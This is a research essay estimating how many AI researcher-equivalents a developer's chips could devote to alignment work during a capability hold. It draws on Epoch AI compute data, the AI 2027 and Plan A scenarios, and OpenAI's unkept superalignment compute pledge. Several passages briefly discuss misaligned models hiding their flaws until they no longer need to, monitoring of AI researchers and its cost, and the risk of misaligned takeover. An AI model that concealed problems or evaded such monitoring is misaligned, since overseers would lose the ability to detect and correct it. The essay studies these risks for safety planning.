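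In the scenario, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's data centres and to raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at the level of the top human experts. This freezes everyone's models, so nobody loses a lead by waiting. These models are more capable than a near-automation model and closer to Carlsmith's alignment MVP.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes in *Introducing Plan A* millions to billions of these AIs working on the world's problems in general, with billions on alignment. Once researchers could trust the AIs to do honest work, he writes, alignment could get "tens of billions of researcher-years". A few billion copies would supply that in ten years if each did the work of one person.

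Alexander's figure for the plan is ten years, but in the story it takes only about five. The characters stop in the mid-2030s and hand some powers of government to aligned AI in 2040. He says the intelligence explosion follows so soon after the handover for the sake of the narrative, and that the AIs could take until 2100 if they needed to.

Less time is available before the handover. Alexander worries that the agreement could collapse. The START and New START arms treaties held for a few decades, but the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The authors also assume that each country could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and they estimate that a secret project using those chips would need somewhat more than ten years to produce its own intelligence explosion. Better chips and algorithms would eventually make dangerous models cheap enough to train almost anywhere. Alexander concludes that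 the work should be finished within a decade or two, and before such a secret project could succeed.

Kokotajlo suggested an even larger workforce in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He found it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could solve alignment in a few years. They would be equivalent to 100 billion human researchers, even without counting the extra hours they could work while humans sleep. Over three years, that would be 300 billion researcher-years, roughly ten times what Alexander had in mind.

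He thought ten years of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough. At the field's current size, that is 6,000 researcher-years. These statements therefore imply only that alignment goes from probably unsolved to plausibly solved somewhere between 6,000 and 300 billion researcher-years. Finnveden's coalition would do more than 6,000 researcher-years of work in its first week, but far less than 300 billion in a century.

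The hardware behind these numbers keeps growing. The AI population in the scenario doubles once or twice a year, within limits that the countries set by trading rights to computing capacity. When a workforce doubles every year, it does about half of its total work in the final year. Ending such a hold a year early would therefore lose about half of the research, while Finnveden's coalition, with its fixed stock of chips, would lose only one year's share.

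Kokotajlo doesn't think labour can replace time entirely. A misaligned model might hide its problems until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't simply test for every failure and fix it. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. These delays add up, and he thinks a few months is probably far too short, even with expert AI help.

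The headcount also overstates the value of the early labour in Plan A. The first AIs may not be aligned, so they would work in guarded data centres under constant monitoring, and much of their first research would go into making AI researchers trustworthy. One author conceded in an online discussion that making the AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The hope is that many people with years of access to roughly human-level AI would make progress on this problem.

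### Three times as fast, with a lead of months

Plan A's alignment roadmap, a supplement that Greenblatt and Larsen describe as a very rough draft, is much less generous. It mainly covers a different situation, which they call Plan C, where there is no international agreement, only one responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises what they think the company should do.

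In Greenblatt and Larsen's plan, the company keeps scaling until its models are generally capable enough to automate both AI research and ongoing safety work. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy enough to take over this work. It keeps some of the lead in reserve, because the AIs will need time to proceed carefully after the handover.

They pause this late because more capable models do more safety work per month, and a company with a short lead has no time to waste. But the company must first get through the earlier stages with dangerous models and limited help.

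Greenblatt expects safety research to go only about 3 times as fast on average in those earlier stages. This average covers the period in which AI goes from speeding up the labour in capability research 3 times to speeding it up 15 times. One of his estimates raises the capability speedup to the power of 0.6, which gives a safety speedup of 1.9 times at the start of the period and 5.1 times at the end.

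He expects safety to lag because its results are harder to check. AI tends to be worse at tasks that are hard to measure, and can write philosophy that looks valid but isn't any good. The field's youth, which Carlsmith also mentions, makes this worse. But extra labour may help safety research more than capability research, because safety research depends less on computing capacity.

This is far below his 2023 figure of 30 times, but the two numbers apply to different models. The 3 is for models before the pause, and the models that the company eventually freezes would be more capable. If the power of 0.6 still held, speeding up safety research 30-fold would require speeding up capability research 290-fold. Greenblatt expects safety to fall a little further behind at higher levels, though he is very unsure.

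The difference from Finnveden is harder to explain. If the 3 means three times as much labour, AI would be adding the equivalent of 1,200 people to a field of 600. If it means research going three times as fast and, as before, doubling the researchers makes research 1.4 times as fast, AI would be adding the equivalent of about 4,800. Finnveden's inputs give 690,000. Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect a shortage of copies, since they also expect huge numbers of fast AIs by the time AI research is automated, and they refer to the forecasts in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

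They expect human understanding to run short. If people have to check that the research is correct, the AIs must slow down to let them catch up, and a smarter model wouldn't produce more usable work. They call misaligned takeover arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, even with all the AI help.

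## How many AI workers could a developer's chips run?

Greenblatt and Larsen's worry about human understanding matters only if a developer can run far more AI researchers than its staff can follow. In 2023, Finnveden tried to estimate how many AI researchers a hypothetical coalition could run with a quarter of the world's chips. Since then, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has estimated how many chips actual developers use and how much work those chips could do. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, made a separate forecast for the earlier *AI 2027* scenario.

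These estimates cover all the chips a developer uses to run its models, or a stated part of them, before anyone decides what share goes to alignment. Some count copies, while others count "workers" that match a human only on tasks AI can already do. Turning either count into researcher-equivalents still requires a conversion rate and a quality discount.

### How many chips does each developer have?

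OpenAI's chip supply is the best documented, because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents. This was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses the specifications of Nvidia's servers, and assumptions about which generations OpenAI rented, to convert these figures into about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. The $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 implies a roughly similar number.

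Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and xAI probably had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about 5 million, more than any other company, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of them. The rest served cloud customers and products such as recommender systems. Meta owned about 2.3 million and also divided them between its AI lab and its other products.

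Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then. Chips take some months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, and OpenAI used 10 to 15% of those. OpenAI's capacity has grown about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to nearly 7 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines a chip's value in H100-equivalents as the number of 8-bit operations it can do per second divided by the number an H100 can do. This measures only arithmetic, not the size and speed of the chip's memory, which often determine how many copies of a model the chip can run.

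### Seven million digital workers

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match on the tasks that GPT-5, its best model at the time, could do. They thought OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in October 2025, when Epoch AI published their post. About 44% of those, or 480,000, ran models for users, and the rest trained models or ran experiments.

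They estimated how many tokens these chips could generate in two ways. The first starts from the hardware. At 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second each, 480,000 H100s could in theory do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. They assumed that the chips reach only 5 to 30% of this peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and settled on about 10²⁵ operations a day. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of GPT-5, but Epoch AI guessed that it uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

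The other way starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, it should have reached about 4 billion a day by September. If the average message is 4,000 tokens long, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for companies that use the models through their own software gives 20 trillion.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI cites Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or over 30 trillion a day. This check is fairly weak because Google's figure probably includes tokens its models read as well as tokens they write.

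Epoch AI uses a figure of about 380 words per minute for the speed of human thought. At that rate, a person thinks 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens, in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, Epoch AI also looked at software tasks that METR uses to test models and knows how long a human needs to complete. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a human an hour. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens over an eight-hour working day, so the same 19 trillion tokens amount to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

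| | Human thinking speed | METR tasks, fewest tokens | METR tasks, most tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per human hour | 30,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Tokens per working day | 240,000 | 800,000 | 8 million |
| Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day | 80 million | 24 million | 2.4 million |

The combined median is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Seven million workers would mean about 2.7 million tokens per worker per working day, or 340,000 per hour. Finnveden's invented rate was 360,000 per hour. The two figures are probably close by luck, since neither comes from measurements of research.

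Denain and colleagues stress that OpenAI couldn't have replaced 7 million employees, because GPT-5 couldn't do many of the things employees do, however many tokens it used. They compare the 7 million with the staff of all the leading AI companies, perhaps 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. But if GPT-5 could do only the coding in an alignment experiment, the experiment would still have had to wait for humans to do the rest.

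### How many tokens make an hour of work?

The conversion rate is the largest source of uncertainty in the 7 million estimate. It ranges from 30,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour, a factor of 33, and the right rate for a particular kind of work could be outside that range. For example, GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. By comparison, the estimate of OpenAI's total chips runs from 800,000 to 1.4 million, less than a factor of two. The hardware estimate of tokens per day covers a factor of ten, which the usage data narrow somewhat.

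METR's tasks are a better guide to research than thinking speed because they at least measure finished work, but they still leave much of research unmeasured. Multiplying the tokens for a one-hour task by eight assumes that a day of work is the same as eight separate hours. A model might fix eight bugs with a day's worth of tokens and still be unable to spend a day finding out why a training method makes models less honest. The rate also leaves out work the model fails at, and METR's tasks all involve software, where it is relatively easy to tell whether the work succeeded.

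Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for the models of 2026. The nearest thing is data on how much text employees have AI write for them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses reports from two companies:

- Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If they used 25 tokens of input for each token of output, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day.
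- Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, this buys about 5 million output tokens.

The rate would be 125,000 tokens per hour of human work if the million tokens at Meta produced as much work as the employee did that day, or 1.25 million if they produced a tenth as much. Nobody knows which is closer, and Apple's figure is only a spending limit. The reports therefore don't establish the rate, but they show that companies will pay for token use on the scale that METR's tasks suggest.

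The estimate depends on whether you count all tokens or only output tokens. At Meta, the total comes to about 24 million tokens per employee per day, of which only about 1 million are output. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion. Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, for example by running programs and reading the results. Most of the tokens they use are text they have already seen, because they reread their earlier work at each step. The developer keeps a processed version of this text in memory, so rereading it takes much less computation than writing it. Dividing a supply of output tokens by the total tokens per worker would give about 26 times too few workers at Meta's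 assumed ratio.

There may be no single rate, even for one model working on one problem. *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check* (Lee, 2026) cites research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied 30-fold, and the model couldn't predict how many tokens it would need. Energy use also depends on how a developer organises the agents. In another experiment Lee describes, an agent that repeatedly reviewed and revised its answers used 136.5 times as much energy as an ordinary chatbot response. Exploring several solutions at once used less than half of that energy and raised accuracy from 67 to 82%. A developer that found a better way to organise its agents during a hold could therefore get more work from the same frozen model and chips.

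### Brains and training runs

Other methods don't rely on token counts. One divides a developer's computing capacity by that of a human brain, which many estimates put at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, a brain would do about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would be enough to match about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

That is about 70 times smaller than 7 million, but the post calls it "around 500× smaller". A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million workers, and the post's summary mentions "tens of millions", so both phrases may come from an earlier version of the calculation. Part of the 70-fold gap arises because the brain method counts brains that run 24 hours a day, whereas the 7 million digital workers each work eight hours. Counted in eight-hour days, the chips could match about 350,000 brains, which reduces the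 gap to a factor of 20.

The rest comes from how many operations each method assumes per token of thought. At 380 words per minute, a person thinks about 8 tokens per second, so the assumed brain uses over 100 trillion operations per token. GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion. Either the model needs hundreds of times fewer operations than a brain for the same thinking, or its tokens are worth much less than human ones, or the guess about the brain is wrong. The brain method can't show which of these is true. It also gives the same answer for any model that runs on the same chips, regardless of how good the model is.

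Before 2025, people more often estimated how many copies of a model could run on the chips that had trained it, as Finnveden did. By one such estimate, the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each writing 10 words per second, and the chips for GPT-5 could run 3 million copies. In 2024 Dario Amodei wrote that by about 2027 a developer could run millions of copies of a model on the hardware that had trained it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

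Three million copies writing 10 words per second would produce about 3.5 trillion tokens a day, less than a fifth of the 19 trillion in the 2025 estimate. That is fairly close for a calculation made before GPT-5 existed. Each copy would write over a million tokens a day, which makes it worth nearly five workers if an hour of human work takes 30,000 tokens, or about a seventh of a worker if it takes 1 million.

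### Trading copies for speed

The number of copies is partly a choice, since a developer can run many slow copies or a few fast ones on the same chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) works through this choice for the leading developer in *AI 2027*.

Each time a model writes a token, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters from memory, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. The chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read memory, therefore limits how fast it can produce tokens. Copies running on the same chip can share one reading of the parameters, but each has its own KV cache. Adding copies therefore increases the chip's total output but slows each copy, because the chip has to read more caches before producing the next token for each one.

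Dean imagines an inference chip that the developer designs for itself in 2027. It has the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200, which is 720 terabytes per second. The model has 10 trillion parameters and takes up 5 terabytes. With some memory set aside, 11 terabytes remain for KV caches, which he estimates is enough for 440 copies that each keep track of 20,000 tokens. To generate one new token for every copy, the chip reads 5 terabytes of parameters and 11 of caches, which it can do 45 times per second.

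To get high speed, he spreads the model over ten chips and has only ten copies share them. Together the chips read 7,200 terabytes per second, and each new token requires reading 5.3 terabytes.

| On 1,000 chips | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that share one set of parameters | 1 | 10 |
| Copies that share one set of parameters | 440 | 10 |
| Memory read for each new token | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
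| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Copies in total | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second in total | about 20 million | 1.35 million |

Making the copies 30 times as fast cuts the developer's total token output by 93%. That would be a very bad choice for running thousands of separate experiments, but it might be worth it for a long proof in which each step depends on the last. If humans think at 8 tokens per second and the copies' tokens were as good as a human's, each fast copy would do about 160 days of human thinking in a day, and each slow copy about five.

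Dean expected the leading developer to choose a middle option in early 2027, running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. These would use 4,000 of the new chips, equivalent to about 400,000 H100s, or 6% of the developer's computing capacity. You can reproduce his figures by assuming that the model is spread over four chips, which 300 copies share. He kept the share of capacity at 6% because he thought additional AI workers would not have enough chips for their experiments.

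These copies would write 69 million tokens per second, or about 6 trillion a day. At 340,000 tokens per human hour, the rate implied by the figure of 7 million workers, they would do the work of about 2.2 million people, or seven people per copy.

The forecast then rises to 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of 2027, though its summary gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Part of the increase comes from more chips, but Dean also expected the developer to fit the same or greater ability into smaller models, going from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion. A developer could do some of this shrinking during a capability hold, as Finnveden suggested, and the gains might be large. According to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper hardware probably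 explains some of that fall, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips shouldn't expect all of it.

### Does the forecast hold up?

Some of Dean's numbers are too optimistic even on his own assumptions. If a model with the dimensions he lists kept a full KV cache, the chip would have room for about 44 copies, not 440. Fitting 440 would require a cache about ten times smaller. Many models use compression methods that can shrink it that much, but Dean doesn't mention one.

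He also considered only memory bandwidth. At two operations per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters needs 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second to generate 20 million tokens per second. That is about the maximum that 1,000 of his chips could perform at 4-bit precision and full utilization.

When Epoch AI compared its model of inference with 111 test runs on Nvidia chips, it found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak bandwidth. At 30% of the bandwidth, each of Dean's 300,000 copies would write about 70 tokens per second rather than 230. Developers can recover some of that speed by having a small model draft several tokens ahead for the large one to check. Epoch AI thinks this can triple writing speed when bandwidth is the limit, but at 65% of peak arithmetic, each copy still couldn't write more than about 170 tokens per second.

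The forecast of chip supply looks much better. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and chipmakers had sold about 20 million. He expected the leading developer to average 1 million in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. OpenAI's capacity grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million during 2025, and if it quadruples again in 2026, it will average a little under 4 million that year.

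His estimate of the world total after 2025 seems too low. He assumed it would grow 2.25 times a year, but Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

The special inference chip is harder to check, but you can compare its ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic with that of ordinary chips. In a March 2026 finding, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips at 70 million terabytes per second, about as much as 20 million H100s would have. That is roughly one H100's worth of bandwidth for each H100's worth of arithmetic, while Dean's chip has two. Bandwidth is growing 4.1 times a year, faster than arithmetic, but ordinary chips still won't reach Dean's ratio by early 2027. A developer using them then would have about a third less bandwidth than he assumed.

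Newer chips have become better at running agents in other ways, though. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. His index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each comes with a long history. The history is 262,000 tokens long and each request adds about 1,000 more, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the same work. By this index, one Nvidia GB300 chip can do as much as eight H200s, the improved version of the H100. In a test with a real model, the GB300 managed only about half of what the index predicted.

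A developer with many new chips could therefore run more agents than an estimate based on its H100-equivalents would give. Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the GB300, provides about half of the world's peak arithmetic but 73% of its capacity to run agents. Moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's next chips, Vera Rubin, should add a further factor of about 2.2.

### Long tasks use up memory

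Chips also generate fewer tokens per second when agents have longer histories to process. Epoch AI estimated how fast the world's Blackwell chips could generate tokens at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second. With 25,000 tokens of input, they could generate 6 billion, and with 128,000, only 500 million, one fortieth of the output with the shortest inputs.

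The same analysis gives a more realistic estimate of the trade-off between copies and speed. Before allowing for lost time, each added copy increases the total number of tokens a rack of 72 Blackwell chips writes, until about 870 copies are running. Beyond that, the rack has no spare arithmetic capacity, so another copy only slows down the others. With 25,000 tokens of input, the limit is about 130 copies.

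These Blackwell chips make up about 40% of the world's supply, or 8 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents performed as well as these chips, they could generate between 9 trillion and 370 trillion tokens a day, depending on the length of the input. The lower figure is about half of the 19 trillion estimated for October 2025, even though it is based on more than three times as many chips.

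An agent doing research would probably be near the lower end, because it has to keep papers, code and earlier experimental results in memory. So for long tasks, the token supply is a large uncertainty, as well as the conversion rate. An estimate that took its token supply from short chats and its conversion rate from day-long projects would be too high.

### How many agents could run worldwide?

*How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (Jason Li, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that between 33 million and 171 million agents could run frontier models at the same time, according to Epoch AI's list of reports.

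Li and Bye (2026) summarise the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li calculated how many GB300s could be made with the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027. Li then multiplied that number by the number of agents one GB300 can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Some of the chips may start running after 2027, because data centres take time to build.

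The faster each agent has to be, the fewer agents a chip can run, as in Dean's example. One benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve before they fall below a required speed. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reports that on this test its GB300 systems run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200.

An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee. Li and Bye therefore equate the agents with 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. They note that this compares hours, not output, since agents can work much faster than people and the quality of their work varies.

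A developer with 10 to 15% of the world's capacity, the share OpenAI used at the end of 2025, could run between 3.3 million and 26 million of these agents. Together they would work as many hours as about 14 million to 108 million people. This would take all of the developer's chips, including the ones it normally uses for training and for customers. The developer's share may also grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the largest developers quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. Two years of this would raise OpenAI's share to between 18 and 27%, enough for roughly 6 million to 46 million agents.

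Counting hours still requires a conversion rate between tokens and human work. Suppose each agent writes 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumes users would accept. Treating an hour of its work as an hour of human work then means assuming 126,000 tokens per human hour. At that rate, an agent running day and night would do the work of 4.2 full-time employees. At 340,000 tokens per human hour, it would do the work of about 1.6, and at 1 million, about half of one. Time spent waiting for programs to run would lower these figures further.

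A more efficient model would allow many more agents. Li and Bye estimate that the world's chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, so a developer with 10 to 15% of the chips could run 190 million to 285 million. I doubt the extra agents would help alignment research much. Even by the smallest estimate for frontier models, a developer could run thousands of agents for every person in McAleese's count, so it would usually do better to use its chips for a more capable model, or for more tokens on each problem, than for another 100 million weaker agents.

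The table lists what each method counts before any quality discount.

| Method | Chips | Main inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed (Denain and colleagues) | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 19 trillion tokens a day; 30,000 tokens per human hour | About 80 million workers |
| METR's software tasks (same post) | Same | 19 trillion tokens a day; 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour | 2.4 million to 24 million workers |
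| Both rates combined (same post) | Same | 19 trillion tokens a day; a mixture of the two rates | 7 million workers (90% interval: 400,000 to 300 million) |
| Human brain (same post) | Same | 10²⁵ operations a day; 10¹⁵ operations per second for a brain | About 100,000 brains, running day and night |
| Reuse of training chips | Those that trained GPT-4 | 10 words per second for each copy | About 300,000 copies |
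| Memory bandwidth (Dean) | 6% of the leading developer's, early 2027 | 4,000 special inference chips; a model with 10 trillion parameters | 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second |
| Memory shipments (Li and Bye) | All those shipped worldwide, 2025 to 2027 | GB300-equivalents; agents per GB300 | 33 million to 171 million agents |
| Memory shipments, scaled to one developer | 10 to 15% of the above | OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 | 3.3 million to 26 million agents |

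## How much of that capacity would alignment research get, and at what cost?

A developer could run millions of agents only if it used every chip it had, and alignment research normally gets a small fraction of them. Finnveden gave alignment research all of his coalition's capacity because he imagined developers who had stopped everything else. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, in which the leading developer races ahead, gives alignment 3% of that developer's internal workloads in early 2027. Those workloads (experiments, running AI researchers, and generating synthetic training text) use 47% of the chips, so alignment gets about 1.4% of the total.

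The choice between these assumptions matters a great deal. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

| Alignment share | Source of the share | H100-equivalents for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Dean's forecast for early 2027 | 24,000 |
| 20% | A fifth of all capacity | 340,000 |
| 70% | Greenblatt's two-year pause | 1.2 million |
| 100% | Finnveden's coalition | 1.7 million |

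The last row is about 70 times the first. OpenAI's capacity has been growing fourfold a year, so the same increase from new chips would take about three years.

Dean calls this part of his forecast a best guess. He gives reasons for most of the other shares but none for the 3%. In his table, alignment's share of internal workloads falls from 5% in 2024 to 3% in 2026, but the total grows so fast that the implied spending on computing for alignment rises from about $70 million to $270 million, and then to $2 billion in 2027.

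Even a small share of that capacity could supply a lot of alignment labour. If 3% of Dean's 300,000 AI researchers worked on alignment, those 9,000 copies would match about 66,000 people at 340,000 tokens per human hour, before any discount for quality. That is 110 times the number of people McAleese counted in the field.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its superalignment team and promised it 20% of the computing capacity the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000, or 1.2% of what it had two years later, so OpenAI could have kept this promise and still ended up near Dean's 1.4%. The company may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger.

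OpenAI didn't keep its promise, according to Fortune (2024). The team could request extra chips between quarterly budgets, but Fortune's sources said senior managers routinely refused. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only 1 to 2% of the company's computing capacity, on its oldest hardware. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

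Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team quit in May 2024 and that the company moved the remaining researchers into its wider research arm. That may have put them closer to the people building the models, but it left no separate team whose share of the chips outsiders could ask about.

### Would a developer use the chips for safety?

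The episode fits one of Carlsmith's worries. He gives two reasons a developer might fail to solve alignment even with an alignment MVP, an AI that matches the top human experts at alignment research. Research at that level may not be enough, however much of it is done. Or the developer may do too little of it, because it runs out of time or doesn't provide the chips, money, staff or attention from its leaders. Carlsmith considers this second kind of failure extremely serious and admits that he has no clever solution beyond developers making the investment.

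Part of the investment has to come before the hold. Carlsmith points out that AI systems do much better at a task when people have put a lot of work into building tools and training the model for it. A developer that had prepared its model only for capability research might get poor alignment research from it at first, and spend the first months of a hold fixing that.

He does think companies have commercial reasons to solve many of the problems with checking an AI's work, because those problems also make it harder to automate other valuable jobs. This is less reassuring for conceptual alignment research, which he thinks is unusually hard to check.

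Carlsmith's worry has less force during a hold, because the chips that would have trained the next model would be free for other work. OpenAI's managers turned down the superalignment team's requests for compute while they had other models to build. During a hold, the developer would probably still have to pay for its chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). The developer's AI researchers would also have less capability research to do.

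In Dean's table for early 2027, the developer uses 30% of its chips for training runs, 27% for synthetic data, 14% for experiments and 6% for AI researchers. If a hold moved all of that to alignment, alignment would get 77% of the chips, or 55 times the share Dean assumes. The other 23% would still serve customers and monitor the AIs. Greenblatt's guess of 70% for a pause is therefore plausible if the developer really wants to use the time for alignment.

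In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used that time to secure its research systems and attack them itself to find weaknesses (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training jobs and evaluations tested the new safeguards. Stopping capability work did free some effort for safety, but this was mostly security work in response to an emergency, and two weeks is too short to show what a developer would do with a year.

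In September, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). At that rate, the 15 safety researchers McAleese listed for OpenAI would have the help of about 47 agents. A company could add far more alignment labour than that by reassigning its other agents, without buying more chips, but somebody would have to find useful problems for them.

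### What else needs the chips

Paying customers are probably alignment research's strongest competition for capacity. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, and expects the shortage to raise the price of access to the best models. A developer in a hold could therefore sell its spare capacity easily, and would be more tempted to do so if its finances were worse. If its competitors kept releasing better models, however, it might lose customers, which would free more chips for research but leave less money to rent them.

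The developer could also prepare for the end of the hold, without breaking it, by running small experiments, generating training data and designing the next training run. A company that expects its competitors to do the same will find it hard to stop preparing.

Some of the chips that go to alignment will have to run experiments instead of AI researchers. Dean's developer uses 2.3 times as much capacity for experiments as for AI researchers in early 2027, and nearly 6 times by the end of the year. The ratio might be lower for alignment if Greenblatt is right that safety research depends less on computing capacity. It could be close to zero for purely conceptual work.

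The AI researchers also need monitoring. Dean assumes that about half of what they read and write is checked by a model that costs a tenth as much to run, which adds 5% to the cost of running them. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That work is the company's riskiest, but a hold would depend on the same kind of work, since many copies of a very capable model would be doing research inside the company.

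A hold could free 77% of a developer's chips. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute needed for everything they do, 64% is left for the research itself. If experiments then take 2.3 times as much compute as AI researchers, the researchers get 19%, or 9% at Dean's ratio for the end of 2027. So even if a developer gave alignment all its chips except those serving customers, the alignment share in the formula for researcher-equivalents would be 0.19 or 0.09. A share of 0.19 would reduce Finnveden's 690,000 researcher-equivalents to about 130,000.

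### What a billion dollars buys

Another way to estimate the labour is to start with a budget. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. At 340,000 output tokens per hour of human work, the output for each hour costs $6.80.

The input is harder to price. If an agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, as in Epoch AI's calculation for Meta, it reads 8.5 million tokens per human hour, which would cost $34 at full price. But most of that is rereading, which takes much less computation. If the developer charges an average of a tenth of the normal price for input, the input costs $3.40 and an hour of work costs about $10 in total.

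For comparison, suppose a human alignment researcher costs $500,000 a year, including salary, benefits and office space, and works 2,000 hours. That is $250 an hour. The table shows what $1 billion would buy at these prices. The AI rows leave out the quality discount and the costs of monitoring and experiments.

| Who does the work | Output tokens per human hour | Cost per hour | Researcher-years from $1 billion |
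|---|---|---|---|
| AI, efficient | 100,000 | $3 | about 170,000 |
| AI, middle estimate | 340,000 | $10 | 50,000 |
| AI, inefficient | 1 million | $30 | about 17,000 |
| AI, inefficient, with all input at full price | 1 million | $120 | about 4,200 |
| Human | – | $250 | 2,000 |

(A year here has 2,000 working hours. The formula for researcher-equivalents counts eight hours for every day of the year, weekends included, which would reduce the 50,000 to about 34,000.)

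At the middle estimate, AI labour costs a twenty-fifth as much as human labour, so it is the better buy if an hour of it is worth more than 4% of a human hour. In the most expensive case, it has to be worth nearly half a human hour, which is much harder to achieve in research that needs good judgement. But the comparison with humans is only partly relevant, because $1 billion would pay for more than three times as many people as the whole field had in 2025, and nobody could hire that many good alignment researchers in a year.

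If experiments cost 2.3 times as much as AI labour, only $300 million of the budget would pay for labour, and the 50,000 researcher-years would fall to 15,000. Adding monitoring would reduce them to about 12,500.

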